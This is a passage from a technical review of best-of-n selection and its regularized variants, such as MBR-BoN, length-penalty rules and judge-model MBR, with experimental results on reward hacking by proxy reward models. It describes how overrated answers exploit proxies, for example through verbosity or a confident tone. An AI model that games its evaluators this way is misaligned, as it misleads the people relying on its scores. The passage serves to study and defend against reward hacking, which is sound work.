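| OASST | 0.39 | 23.6 | 41.4 | 52.5 | 52.7 | 44.9 | 50.4 | 13.4 |
| SHP-Large | 0.38 | 23.7 | 39.2 | 52.4 | 49.9 | 19.9 | 49.5 | 18.5 |
| SHP-XL | 0.50 | 15.1 | 33.2 | 50.1 | 50.8 | 13.9 | 49.6 | 11.8 |
| PairRM | 0.34 | 23.3 | 40.0 | 50.1 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 24.3 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 0.75 | 0.8 | 6.1 | 49.9 | 50.2 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 1.4 |

MBR-BoN scored above 50% in 10 of the 15 cases, exactly 50% in one and below 50% in four. Its average was 51.8%, but this falls to 50.6% without the two cases with SHP models on harmlessness prompts. With RM-Mistral-7B, the strongest proxy, MBR-BoN scored 49.9% on all three sets of prompts.

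Many of the small differences could be chance. If the two rules never chose the same answer, the standard error of a win rate near 50% would be about 1.8 points for 805 prompts and 1.6 points for 1,000. Ties make it smaller, but they also make the win rate harder to interpret. If MBR-BoN changes a share *d* of the answers and the new answer wins with probability *w*, its win rate is

$$\frac{1}{2} + d\left(w - \frac{1}{2}\right).$$

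The 50.7% win rate with PairRM on AlpacaFarm could mean that MBR-BoN changed 7% of the answers and won 60% of those comparisons, which would be the selective correction of bad choices that one would want from a defence against exploits. It could also mean that MBR-BoN changed 70% of the answers and won 51% of those comparisons, which would be close to swapping answers at random.

The tuning also made large losses unlikely. A very small β leaves almost every best-of-n choice unchanged, so tuning could make MBR-BoN nearly identical to best-of-n wherever similarity did not help. This happened with PairRM on harmlessness prompts, where the tuned β was 0.0001 and the win rate was exactly 50%. Best-of-n was not tuned, since *n* stayed at 128. A smaller *n* might have achieved some of the same improvement where large pools do harm.

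### The two clear improvements

MBR-BoN's best result, a 62.2% win rate, came with SHP-Large as the proxy on harmlessness prompts. To reach that rate, MBR-BoN must have changed at least 24% of the answers, even if every changed answer won its comparison. The proxy's rank correlation with the gold reward was only 0.09, probably because the SHP models predict what people will find helpful, and a helpful answer to a harmful request can be harmful.

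In this case a random sample also beat best-of-n, with a win rate of 52.7%. Choosing the highest-scoring of 128 samples thus seems to have been slightly worse than choosing at random, even though the proxy had a weak positive correlation with the gold reward over the whole pool. Reward hacking would produce this pattern, but the difference is less than two standard errors.

MBR decoding, which ignores the proxy, reached 57.4%. Adding the proxy reward raised the figure to 62.2%, so the scores contained some useful information. One possible explanation, which the method was designed around, is that the SHP-Large scores were misleading mainly for unusual answers. If so, once the similarity term had ruled those out, the reward could help to choose among the rest.

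MBR-BoN could also have improved the results for a reason unrelated to exploits. In every row of the table, MBR decoding did better against best-of-n than a random sample did, which shows that typical answers tend to have higher gold rewards. The MBR score is then a second, independent indicator of quality, and combining two weak indicators usually gives a better one, even if neither has any special problem with outliers. To separate the explanations, one could check whether MBR-BoN rejected answers that the proxy had greatly overrated, or whether the improvement came from many small changes across the pool.

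A better reward model would help a developer more than either method. The MBR column allows a rough comparison of the proxies, because MBR decoding returns the same answers whichever proxy best-of-n uses. On harmlessness prompts, these answers beat best-of-n with SHP-Large 57.4% of the time, but beat best-of-n with RM-Mistral-7B only 14.8%. Replacing the proxy therefore made a much larger difference than adding a similarity term.

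Some of RM-Mistral-7B's apparent strength may come from errors it shares with Eurus, since both started from Mistral 7B. But a random sample beat its choices only 0.8% to 7.1% of the time, and shared errors are unlikely to explain most of such a large advantage.

### The KL and stochastic rules

KL-regularized best-of-n never did better than best-of-n, and with the SHP models it often did much worse, falling to 13.9% on helpfulness prompts with SHP-XL. The scale of the rewards probably explains this. For MBR-BoN, the tuned β was at most 1 with the SHP models but at least 15 with OASST, which suggests that the SHP models' scores lie much closer together. If so, the KL penalty may outweigh the differences in reward and favour the shortest answers even at β = 0.0001, the smallest value that Ichihara and colleagues tried.

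The stochastic Wasserstein rule scored between 49.5% and 51.2%, averaging 50.0%. This rule has the robustness guarantee, whereas MBR-BoN has only a weaker one. On harmlessness prompts with SHP-Large, where robustness should have helped the most, it scored 51.2% against MBR-BoN's 62.2%. The worst-case theorem therefore does not explain MBR-BoN's success well. MBR-BoN may do better because it favours central answers, while the stochastic rule only limits how far the whole distribution moves.

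The stochastic KL rule did worst. Its win rate was below that of a random sample in 10 of the 15 cases, and at most 2.4 points above it in the other five. Ichihara and colleagues suggest that the actual errors in the rewards may have been larger than the theorem allows, and that the reference model's probabilities are too weakly related to quality.

These suggestions do not fully explain the numbers. The stochastic KL rule returns an answer *y* with a probability proportional to

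$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta} = \exp\left(\frac{R(y) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\beta}\right).$$

The numerator on the right is what the ordinary KL rule maximizes. At β = 0.0001, an answer whose numerator is 0.01 higher than a rival's is *e*¹⁰⁰ times as likely to be chosen, so the stochastic rule should nearly always return the same answer as the ordinary one. With OASST on AlpacaFarm, it should have been able to reach about 47.7%, but it scored 12.6%. This gap makes the rule's figures poor evidence about the idea behind it. One possible reason for the gap is overflow, since *e* raised to *R*/β can easily be too large for a computer to store when β is tiny.

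### A rule that favours longer answers

Ichihara and colleagues also tested a rule that needs neither embeddings nor probabilities. It returns

$$\arg\max_{y \in Y}\left[R(x, y) - \frac{\beta}{|y|}\right],$$

where |*y*| is the number of tokens in the answer. The deduction shrinks as the answer gets longer. At β = 20, it is 0.4 points for an answer of 50 tokens, 0.2 for 100 and 0.1 for 200. The rule therefore mainly penalizes very short answers and makes little distinction between long ones.

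Ichihara and colleagues call this a form of regularization, but it works in the opposite direction to the others. They start with a distribution μ that gives each answer in the pool a probability of 1/(*Z*|*y*|), where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Like the reference model, μ favours short answers. They then measure how far the selected answer is from μ by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. For a single answer, it comes to

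$$\text{TV}(\mathbb{1}_y, \mu) = 1 - \frac{1}{Z|y|}.$$

The rule adds a multiple of this distance to the reward, whereas a proximity penalty would subtract it to keep answers close to the reference model. Dropping the constant and absorbing *Z* into β gives the formula above. The rule is meant to counteract the reference model's bias towards short answers.

The length rule nevertheless did about as well as MBR-BoN. Its win rate was above 50% in 12 of the 15 cases and below 50% in only one, at 49.9%. It averaged 51.3%, or 50.8% without the two SHP cases on harmlessness prompts, where MBR-BoN was clearly better. The length rule had the higher win rate in nine cases, MBR-BoN had the higher one in five, and they tied in one. The length rule also gained a little with RM-Mistral-7B, which MBR-BoN never did.

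To find out why it worked, Ichihara and colleagues took the five answers with the highest proxy rewards in each pool and calculated the correlation between length and gold reward. The table compares this with the correlation over the whole pool.

| | Whole pool | OASST top 5 | SHP-Large top 5 | SHP-XL top 5 | PairRM top 5 | RM-Mistral-7B top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | 0.11 | 0.27 | −0.04 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
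| Harmlessness | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| Helpfulness | 0.07 | 0.28 | −0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.06 |

These averages over prompts roughly match the pattern of win rates, though the values for single prompts varied widely. Among the answers OASST scored highest, longer ones tended to have higher gold rewards, and the length rule scored between 52.0% and 52.7% with OASST. With SHP-Large on helpfulness prompts, where length had no such relation to the gold reward, the rule scored 49.9%. PairRM does not fit, because its correlations were fairly high but the rule gained almost nothing. Ichihara and colleagues suspected that the largest β in their main tests, 20, was too small for PairRM, so they ran further tests with values up to 5,000.

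The correlations have two possible interpretations. The proxy, OASST, may score detailed answers too low, in which case longer answers really are better and the rule corrects a fault in the proxy. Alternatively, the gold model, Eurus, may score long answers too high, in which case the rule only moves the selection towards Eurus's bias. Gold rewards alone cannot show which interpretation is correct.

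The length rule could also make matters worse, because its bonus for length can favour a wrong answer that the reward model already overrates. Yu and colleagues used OASST to score answers to school mathematics problems. In one, Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. The question asks for the difference between Raymond and David, which is 100 pounds. One long step-by-step answer took half of David's amount instead of half of Sarah's and arrived at 50. OASST scored it higher than 99.8% of the answers. Yu and colleagues conclude that reward models can reward verbosity instead of quality, and that this matters more in large pools, which contain more elaborate answers.

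### Similarity or length?

If a length rule that ignores meaning does about as well as MBR-BoN, MBR-BoN may work partly through length. Its similarity term could favour longer answers indirectly, because an answer that covers most of the usual points will probably resemble the rest of the pool more than a one-line reply that covers only one. Very short answers would then have low MBR scores, and MBR-BoN would avoid them, as the length rule does.

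The win rates give some support to this idea. Across the 15 cases, the two rules' win rates have a correlation of 0.85, which falls to 0.47 without the two SHP cases on harmlessness prompts. But the win rates could also rise and fall together simply because any reasonable change helps when best-of-n is doing badly.

Similarity also seems to contribute something beyond length. With SHP-Large on helpfulness prompts, MBR-BoN reached 52.4%, even though length had no positive relation to the gold reward among the top answers and the length rule gained nothing. With SHP-Large on harmlessness prompts, MBR-BoN gained 12.2 points over best-of-n, while the length rule gained 4.8. Length could therefore plausibly explain the small gains with OASST, but probably not most of the large gain with SHP-Large.

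This is inferred from win rates and has not been measured directly. A simple test would compare the lengths of the answers that best-of-n and MBR-BoN select from the same pools. A stricter test would apply both rules only to answers of similar length, or remove the part of the MBR score that length predicts before adding the score to the reward. If MBR-BoN kept its advantage in the stricter test, length could not be the reason.

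### Tests with other language models

Mistral 7B dates from 2023, and newer models may produce different pools of answers. A selection rule has less to correct when a model rarely gives a bad answer, and the similarity term has little effect when the answers are all alike. Ichihara and colleagues repeated the comparison with Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, two open models from 2024 that had been further trained as assistants. They report the same overall result for Qwen as for Mistral, with MBR-BoN outperforming the baseline rules on AlpacaFarm. The gold model was again Eurus, so this test doesn't show whether the finding holds under another standard of quality.

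Independent replications with more recent models are hard to find. Yu and colleagues, who tested a different remedy in 2026, discuss MBR-BoN but consider it impractical even for moderately large pools because its computing time grows with the square of *n*. With cosine similarity, however, comparing each answer with the mean embedding gives the same MBR scores in linear time. A new comparison in pools of several hundred answers would therefore take little computation once the answers have been generated, and best-of-*n* is most likely to fail in pools of that size.

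## Choosing the regularization strength

The experimenters used the gold reward model to tune β for every MBR-BoN result in the previous section. The best values differed by a factor of 400 or more between combinations of proxy and prompts. Part of that variation comes only from the numerical scale of the rewards, and part comes from how far the proxy can be trusted. A developer without a gold model needs another source of trusted judgements to tune β, though perhaps only a small one.

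### The tuning procedure and its results

Jinnai and colleagues set aside 1,000 development prompts from each of the three prompt sets and sampled 128 answers to each prompt. They ran MBR-BoN with values of β from 0.000001 to 20, scored the selected answers with the gold model, and kept the β with the best result. They then used that β on the test prompts for every pool size, not just 128. Tuning takes little compute once the rewards and MBR scores exist, because trying another β only means adding them again with a different weight.

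Ichihara and colleagues followed almost the same procedure, with values from 0.0001 to 20 and two more proxies. The table shows the tuned values from both papers, with Jinnai and colleagues' value first where they differ.

| | OASST | SHP-Large | SHP-XL | PairRM | RM-Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | 20 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 20 | 0.1 |
| Helpfulness | 20 / 15 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 20 | 0.5 |
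| Harmlessness | 20 | 2 / 1 | 2 / 1 | 0.0001 | 5 |

Neither team tried a β above 20, so the best value for OASST may be higher, and a wider search might have made MBR-BoN's small gains with this proxy somewhat larger. The best β cannot be infinite, because that would be the same as MBR decoding, which did clearly worse than best-of-n with OASST.

The best values of β for PairRM span the whole range. This probably has little to do with the prompts, because MBR-BoN's win rate with PairRM stayed between 50.0% and 50.7%. When no value of β makes much difference, chance largely determines which one comes out best. The same is true of RM-Mistral-7B, with which MBR-BoN never produced a gain.

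### Reward scale and proxy quality

On AlpacaFarm, the tuned β for OASST was 40 times that for SHP-Large. If OASST's scores were also spread 40 times as widely, the two values would regularize equally strongly. Comparing β across reward models is therefore misleading. On harmlessness prompts, β was 5 for RM-Mistral-7B and 1 or 2 for SHP-Large, although RM-Mistral-7B agreed with the gold model far better.

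Comparing tuned values of β within one reward model largely avoids the problem of scale. SHP-Large agreed best with the gold reward on helpfulness prompts, less on AlpacaFarm and hardly at all on harmlessness prompts. Its tuned β rose as agreement fell, from 0.05 on helpfulness prompts to 0.5 on AlpacaFarm and at least 1 on harmlessness prompts. SHP-XL showed the same pattern.

Jinnai and colleagues also kept the proxy, prompts and answers fixed and changed only the gold model. With SHP-Large as the proxy, the best β was close to 0 when the gold model was the closely related SHP-XL. The best β was between 0.1 and 1 when the gold model was OASST or PairRM, which agree much less with SHP-Large. More regularization was therefore better when the proxy agreed less with the gold model. The scale of the proxy rewards cannot explain this difference, since the rewards were identical.

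Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, varied the proxy's accuracy directly. They combined an artificial reward model with the probabilities that LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that reads images and text, gave to the options in multiple-choice science questions. They tuned both weights on 200 questions with known answers and tested them on 4,041 others. The best weight on LLaVA's probabilities was close to zero when the proxy was accurate and larger when its accuracy was middling. When the proxy was right at most 40% of the time, about the rate of random guessing on these questions, the best weight on the reward was zero or negative. A negative weight helped because such a proxy mostly pointed to wrong options. MBR-BoN cannot give the reward a negative weight, because even an infinite β only makes it ignore the reward.

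A formula from the same paper shows how scale and quality combine. Take a good and a bad answer to the same prompt. Let *d*_R be the average amount by which the good answer leads in reward and *s*_R the standard deviation of that lead, and let *d*_M and *s*_M be the same quantities for the MBR score. If both leads follow bell curves and are uncorrelated, the weighted sum ranks the good answer first most often when

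$$\beta = \frac{d_M / s_M^2}{d_R / s_R^2}.$$

Suppose the good answer leads by 0.5 reward points on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and by 0.02 in MBR score, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Then β should be (0.02/0.05²)/(0.5/1²) = 8/0.5 = 16. If we double every reward, *d*_R doubles and *s*_R² quadruples, so β should be 32. β should also be 32 if we keep the original scale but make the proxy worse, so that the good answer leads by only 0.25 points. We therefore can't tell from a tuned β alone whether the rewards were rescaled or the proxy got worse.

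The formula is only a rough guide for best-of-n, because it concerns average pairs and exploits come from the extremes. Wang and colleagues tested the general version, which allows for correlation, on school mathematics problems, using the probabilities that four language models gave to each solution as scores. For three of the four reference models, accuracy with the formula's weights was within about three percentage points of accuracy with directly tuned weights. For the fourth, it was 43% compared with 63% for tuned weights, which they attribute to numerical instability.

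### How exact β has to be

Jinnai and colleagues report that MBR-BoN beat best-of-n over a wide range of β on AlpacaFarm. Consistent with this, the two papers' best β on harmlessness prompts with the SHP models differed by a factor of two, even though both teams used the same language model and the same kind of development set.

Setting β too low is safer than setting it too high. If β is too low, reward hacking remains a problem, but if it is far too high, the rule behaves like MBR decoding, which usually did worse than best-of-n. With a good reward model such as RM-Mistral-7B, a β that high would lose most of the reward model's benefit. It would have done little harm with SHP-Large on harmlessness prompts, where even MBR decoding beat best-of-n.

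After the main experiment, Jinnai and colleagues repeated the tuning with 10 to 1,000 development prompts. Ten prompts were enough to find a β close to the best one, and MBR-BoN with that β outperformed best-of-n.

Ten prompts are too few to measure small differences in quality. The standard error of a win rate from ten comparisons is about 16 percentage points, while most of MBR-BoN's gains were below 3 points. Average gold rewards carry more information than wins and losses, but the main reason ten prompts were enough to choose β is probably that many values work about equally well.

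### The need for trusted judgements

This procedure is somewhat circular. People use MBR-BoN because they do not trust the reward model, but they need reliable judgements to tune the regularization strength. If they had a reliable gold model, they could use it to select answers directly.

One reply is that a trusted evaluator may be available but require too much compute to run on every answer. Khalaf and colleagues make this case for HedgeTune, which tunes *n* or a similar setting with a single round of true-reward scores. These could come from a larger reward model or a language model acting as a judge. After that, only the proxy, which needs less compute, has to run.

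Choosing β can also take very few judgements, because only answers that win at some β need to be judged. In the five-answer pool from the worked example, only A, B and E ever win, so three judgements would cover every possible β. Larger pools have more potential winners, but usually only a handful. With ten pools of 128 answers, people could probably judge all the potential winners in an afternoon, whereas scoring every answer would take 1,280 judgements.

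This reply works for average quality but not for rare, serious exploits. If an exploit wins on one prompt in 100, ten development prompts have a 90% chance of containing no example of it. The tuning would then favour whatever β suits ordinary answers, which might be too low to block the exploit. A developer worried about a particular kind of exploit would do better to include prompts known to produce it.

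The judgements must also not share the proxy's errors. Otherwise tuning will select too little regularization, as it probably did when SHP-XL was the gold model and SHP-Large was the proxy. A few human judgements may therefore be more useful than thousands of scores from a closely related reward model.

The same judgements could also be used to tune other methods. HedgeTune uses them to find the best *n* for ordinary best-of-n, or the best λ for soft best-of-n, which draws an answer at random with probability proportional to exp(λ*R*). In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues reversed the proxy's ranking of the top 5% of answers and left the rest accurate. With about 50 samples or more, tuned soft best-of-n had a true reward about 10% higher than best-of-n. When the proxy always disagreed with the true reward, the best λ was zero, which means ignoring the proxy altogether. A fair test of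 MBR-BoN would tune each of these alternatives on the same ten prompts.

### One β for every pool size

Larger candidate pools can require a larger β, because the worst exploit's reward lead may keep growing while its similarity gap does not (see the section on mathematical guarantees).

Suppose the pool always contains a typical answer with an accurate reward. The other answers are equally good, but their rewards have errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the most overrated answer has an MBR score 0.32 below the typical answer's. The table shows roughly how large β must be to reject the most overrated answer if the errors are normally distributed, and if they follow an exponential distribution, which produces more extreme overestimates.

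| *n* | 16 | 128 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 5.5 | 8.1 | 10.1 |
| Exponential | 7.4 | 13.9 | 20.3 |

A β tuned for 128 answers would be higher than necessary for 16 and too low for 1,000. The β needed may rise less with pool size than this suggests, because a larger pool also contains more ordinary answers with inflated scores, which reduce the exploit's scoring lead.

Jinnai and colleagues tuned β at their largest pool size, 128 answers, so if that value was wrong for smaller pools, it regularized too much. This seems to have done little harm, since the results for smaller pools were similar to those for the largest. But reusing one β is untested in pools of several hundred or a thousand answers, where it would be too low and best-of-n is most at risk of reward hacking.

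### One β for every prompt

The β needed to reject an exploit depends on how similar a prompt's answers are to each other. Answers to a factual question may be so alike that even an exploit's MBR score is only 0.02 below the others, while for a story request the gap may be 0.3. If the exploit's reward is 0.8 higher, β must be above 40 for the factual question but only above 2.7 for the story. A single β between these values would penalize unusual stories heavily and still select the exploit on the factual question, which is close to the opposite of what most users would want.

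The spread of the rewards varies between prompts too. A common remedy is to standardize them within each pool, by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation σ_R. Only the division affects the choice, and it gives

$$\arg\max_{y \in Y} \left[\frac{R(x,y)}{\sigma_R} + \beta M(y)\right] = \arg\max_{y \in Y} \left[R(x,y) + \beta\,\sigma_R\, M(y)\right],$$

so the standardized rule is MBR-BoN with a β that is proportional to the spread of the rewards. If we also standardize the MBR scores and give them a weight *w*, the effective β is *w* σ_R/σ_M, where σ_M is the standard deviation of the MBR scores. Doubling all the rewards then changes nothing, and the same *w* has a comparable meaning for OASST and SHP-Large.

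In the five-answer pool, σ_R is 0.64 and σ_M is 0.125, so equal weights (*w* = 1) correspond to β = 5.1. The rule returns B because B wins when β is between 2.5 and 30. Raising the exploit's reward from 2.4 to 10 increases σ_R to 3.6 and the effective β to 28.7. It also narrows the range in which B wins to between 26.25 and 30, so the rule still returns B. With β fixed at 5.1, the rule would have returned the exploit.

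The protection comes from standardization, which limits an answer's reward to √(*n* − 1) standard deviations above the mean, however overrated the answer is. The limit is 2 in this pool of five, so E could not win at *w* = 1 however high its raw reward. In a pool of 128 the limit is 11.3, which gives much weaker protection. HedgeTune replaces proxy scores with percentiles, which run from 0 to 1 for any pool size. If MBR-BoN did the same, no exploit could lead by more than 1, but the rule would ignore how much better one answer scored than the next.

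Standardization also has drawbacks. If all the answers to a prompt are about equally good, their rewards differ mostly by noise, and dividing by a small σ_R magnifies that noise. If one answer really is much better than the rest, its high reward increases σ_R and so strengthens the penalty against it. *w* must still be tuned to the quality of the proxy, although standardization makes that tuning easier to transfer.

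### Methods that adapt to the prompt

In robot simulations with 75 candidates, Khattar and colleagues replaced best-of-n with soft best-of-n and tried four regularization strengths on all 60 test cases. No strength was best for both task completion and safety under every kind of simulator error, and they describe the improvement as modest.

Reward shaping methods change the reward instead of the penalty. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) computes a separate bound on the reward for each prompt. For MBR-BoN, such a bound would limit how far an exploit's reward could exceed those of other candidates, making a fixed β safer in large pools. The method still needs tuning, since the overall bound, the shaping strength and the weight on the reward were selected with validation data in the experiments. The selected weight was the one that performed best before reward hacking began.

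Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, adjust the selection rule to each prompt without any gold rewards for that prompt. They scale the rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and sort them from highest to lowest, *r*₁ to *r*ₙ. They then look at the top *K*, where *K* is about √*n*, and calculate

$$\hat{\kappa} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \log\frac{1 - r_{K+1}}{1 - r_i}, \qquad q = 1 + \frac{\hat{\kappa}}{\hat{\kappa} + \kappa_0}.$$

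The estimate κ̂ is large when the top scores are much closer to the maximum than the next score down is. The constant κ₀ is the median of κ̂ over many prompts. The resulting *q*, which lies between 1 and 2, determines how strongly the rule favours high rewards. A value of 1 gives the exponential weighting of KL regularization, and 2 gives the linear weighting of the more cautious chi-squared rule.

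For a pool of 16 whose five highest rewards are 0.62, 0.60, 0.55, 0.52 and 0.50, setting κ₀ = 0.1 gives κ̂ = 0.16 and *q* = 1.62. If the top reward were 0.98 instead, κ̂ would be 0.90 and *q* would be 1.90, so the rule would be more cautious because one score stands out. With rewards divided by a temperature of 0.1, an answer with a reward of 0.98 is about 45 times as likely to be chosen as one with 0.60 when *q* is near 1, but only about 1.5 times as likely when *q* is 2.

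Hsu and colleagues tested the method on mathematics and multiple-choice questions with three small language models, four reward models and pools of up to 1,024 answers. Best-of-n lost accuracy in large pools, and the chi-squared rule stopped improving early. The adaptive rule reached a higher peak than the chi-squared rule and did not lose accuracy as best-of-n did. On AlpacaFarm, κ̂ varied widely across 500 prompts, which supports adjusting the rule to each prompt.

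The method still has a temperature to tune. Hsu and colleagues warn that κ̂ is noisy in pools of fewer than 50 answers and unreliable when the rewards form several clusters. The method also uses only the rewards, so it does not measure whether a high-scoring answer resembles the others. A version of MBR-BoN could use κ̂ to raise β on prompts where the top scores stand out. This would strengthen the penalty where an exploit is most likely, but a rare excellent answer is also most likely on those prompts. Choosing how much to raise β would again require some trusted judgements.

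## Comparisons by judge models and human raters

The utility function in MBR decoding can be a judge model instead of a measure of resemblance. A judge model is a language model that grades one answer while using another as its reference. On everyday prompts, MBR decoding with a judge model did better than best-of-n with the same judge. In translation, however, human raters did not generally rate outputs selected with a single automatic metric above the model's default output, even where scores on other metrics were clearly higher.

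### A judge model as the utility function

Judge models tend to agree more with people when they can compare an answer with a good human-written one, but a chatbot answering a new question has no such reference. In *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk*, Wu, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) used the other answers in the sample pool as references. The judge grades each answer once against each of the others, and the average of these grades is the answer's MBR score.

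The main judge was Prometheus 2 7B, a version of Mistral 7B that its developers retrained to grade answers. It reads the question, a marking scheme, the answer and a reference, then writes a short explanation and a grade from 1 to 5. It can also grade an answer without a reference, so the same judge can score answers for both minimum Bayes risk decoding and best-of-n, which allows a direct comparison of the two.

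Unlike cosine similarity, a judge can take the question into account. In the wine-stain example, answer A gave useful advice and answer E only flattered the user. Their cosine similarity was 0.2 whichever was the reference. With A as the reference, a judge would probably give E a 1, because E contains no advice. With E as the reference, it might still give A a 4, because A answers the question.

Resemblance to the reference still matters with a judge model. When Wu and colleagues used Llama 3 as a judge, they described the reference in the prompt as "the best possible answer provided by a human expert" and told the judge that a good answer should share its content and style. The reference was actually another sample. A judge that follows these instructions may give a correct answer a low grade because it differs from an incorrect reference.

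The judge's grade for a pair of answers depends on which one is the reference, so minimum Bayes risk decoding needs 870 grades for a pool of 30 answers, while best-of-n needs 30. The mean-embedding shortcut does not work with a judge.

### Results with Llama 2 and Llama 3

Wu and colleagues tested five chat models from 2023 and 2024: Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion. For each prompt, they sampled 30 answers at a temperature of 0.3, which is low enough to make improbable words rare and the answers fairly similar. The baseline was greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token.

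On the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4o compared each answer with one from GPT-4, and the benchmark adjusted the win rate for length. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o graded answers from 1 to 10. The table shows the average change from greedy decoding across the five models. ROUGE measures how many words two texts share, and SFR is an embedding model.

| | AlpacaEval 2.0 (percentage points) | MT-Bench (grade) |
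|---|---|---|
| MBR with Prometheus | +3.6 | +0.28 |
| Best-of-n with Prometheus | +1.7 | +0.13 |
| MBR with BERTScore | +1.5 | +0.08 |
| MBR with ROUGE | +1.3 | +0.11 |
| MBR with SFR embeddings | −1.4 | +0.03 |
| Longest answer in the pool | −3.5 | −0.04 |

With Prometheus MBR, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 won 23.4% of its AlpacaEval comparisons, slightly more than the 22.8% that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 won with greedy decoding. Prometheus MBR raised Llama 3 70B's win rate from 42.7% to 46.0%, although that model was ten times the size of the judge.

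The improvement from word overlap is less impressive. MBR with ROUGE gained an average of 1.85 points on the smallest and largest Llama 2 models, but sampling a single answer, with each token restricted to the most probable options that together carry half of the probability, gained 1.5 points.

Wu and colleagues also had GPT-4o sort the AlpacaEval prompts by type. Prometheus MBR helped with most types, and the largest gains were in technical writing, recommendations and creative writing. MBR can help with creative writing even though a typical story is not obviously a good one, because a judge can give a high grade to a story whose plot is nothing like the reference's. A high MBR score therefore need not mean that the story is conventional.

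Performance improved less on coding and mathematics. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because strict standards of correctness leave fewer good answers in a pool, and because judges struggle with difficult reasoning. Only about 26 prompts (3.2%) were mathematical, so the result for mathematics is imprecise.

They then compared MBR and best-of-n with six judges on MT-Bench. The table again shows the average change from greedy decoding.

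| Judge | Best-of-n | MBR |
|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 2 7B | +0.13 | +0.28 |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | +0.24 | +0.39 |
| JudgeLM 7B | −0.01 | +0.22 |
| JudgeLM 33B | +0.01 | +0.31 |
| Llama 3 8B | +0.10 | +0.28 |
| Llama 3 70B | +0.06 | +0.41 |

MBR received the higher grade in all 30 combinations of judge and language model. The combinations share the same 80 questions, so they are not independent tests, but such a consistent result is unlikely to be due to chance.

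Best-of-n did much better with a trained reward model. In an appendix, Wu and colleagues report that best-of-n with Starling-RM-7B gained 0.34 on MT-Bench, slightly more than the 0.28 for MBR with Prometheus. Best-of-n beat MBR for three of the five language models and needed 30 scores per prompt instead of 870 grades. They suggest that Starling may be better suited to chat, and that its continuous scores can separate answers to which Prometheus would give the same grade. MBR with Llama 3 70B as the judge gained more than either, but that judge is ten times as large. The main results therefore show that MBR is a better way to use a judge model, but not that it beats best-of-n with a good reward model, which is the usual form of best-of-n.

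### The human study

Four volunteers compared pairs of answers that Llama 2 70B gave to AlpacaEval prompts, with 60 pairs for each comparison. They preferred the Prometheus MBR answer to the greedy one 18 times and the greedy one 10 times, and had no preference in the other 32. When they compared Prometheus best-of-n with greedy decoding, they preferred best-of-n 13 times and greedy 11 times, and had no preference in the other 36.

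The volunteers' choices put the methods in the same order as GPT-4o's, but the evidence is weak. If the volunteers had no real preference, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 10 would still occur about 18% of the time. They also never compared MBR directly with best-of-n.

Wu and colleagues say this study rules out reward hacking in their experiments, by which they mean the judge favouring answers that did well on the benchmarks but were really worse. The study makes a large, general decline in quality unlikely, but its sample of 60 is too small to rule out occasional exploits. If 2% of the selected answers were exploits, a sample of 60 would have a 30% chance of containing none, and one or two would hardly change the totals.

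A second pair of comparisons gave clearer results. Wu and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on its own answers in three rounds of DPO. In each round, they sampled 12 answers to each of 3,000 prompts and used the ones with the highest and lowest MBR scores as the better and worse answers. The volunteers preferred the final model's answers 28 times and the original model's 6 times. When best-of-n with the same judge chose the training pairs, they preferred the trained model's answers 20 times and the original's 7 times. On AlpacaEval, the original model won 8.2% of comparisons, the best-of-n version 12.8% and the MBR version 15.3%.

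This training is a harder test of the judge than picking one answer from 30, because a model can learn to produce whatever the judge overrates. The volunteers' clear preference suggests that most of the improvement was real. However, the answers became longer in every round. AlpacaEval adjusts for length, but the volunteers may have liked answers simply for being longer, as AlpacaFarm's annotators did. When Wu and colleagues trained a model with ROUGE as the utility function instead of Prometheus, the gains were small, and the model got worse in the third round.

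### Better grading or averaged errors

Wu and colleagues offer two explanations for MBR's advantage over best-of-n. The judges may grade more accurately when they have a reference, or averaging many grades may cancel out some of the judges' mistakes.

Earlier research supports the first explanation, but it mostly used references written by people. A sample from the same model is a worse reference, especially when most of the pool contains the same error. Averaging can help even if the references add no information, because a judge that gives whole-number grades often gives several answers the same top grade. If 10 of 30 answers tie for the top grade, best-of-n has to choose among them arbitrarily, but an average of 29 grades will usually separate them. Ties might also explain why Llama 3 70B did no better as a best-of-n judge than the much weaker Llama 3 8B.

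Two more tests would help to separate the explanations. Grading each answer 29 times without a reference and averaging the results would isolate the effect of averaging. Grading each answer once, with a single reference, would isolate the effect of the reference.

Some of the benefit may also come from consensus itself. Wu and colleagues showed Llama 3.1 all 30 of its answers at once and asked it to pick the most representative one, regardless of quality. This gained 2.35 points over greedy decoding on AlpacaEval, averaged over two model sizes, about half the 4.85 points gained by Prometheus MBR. The result might differ if something other than a language model decided which answer was most representative.

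None of this shows that MBR decoding blocked exploits. Suppose that *q*(*y*) is an answer's true quality, *b*(*y*) is a bias that the judge shows towards that answer with any reference, and ε is a random error in a single grade. The MBR score is then

$$M(y) = q(y) + b(y) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\varepsilon(y, y_j).$$

The last term shrinks as *n* grows because the random errors cancel, but the bias that makes an answer an exploit does not shrink. For example, if a judge gives an extra point for a confident tone regardless of the reference, the average will also be a point too high.

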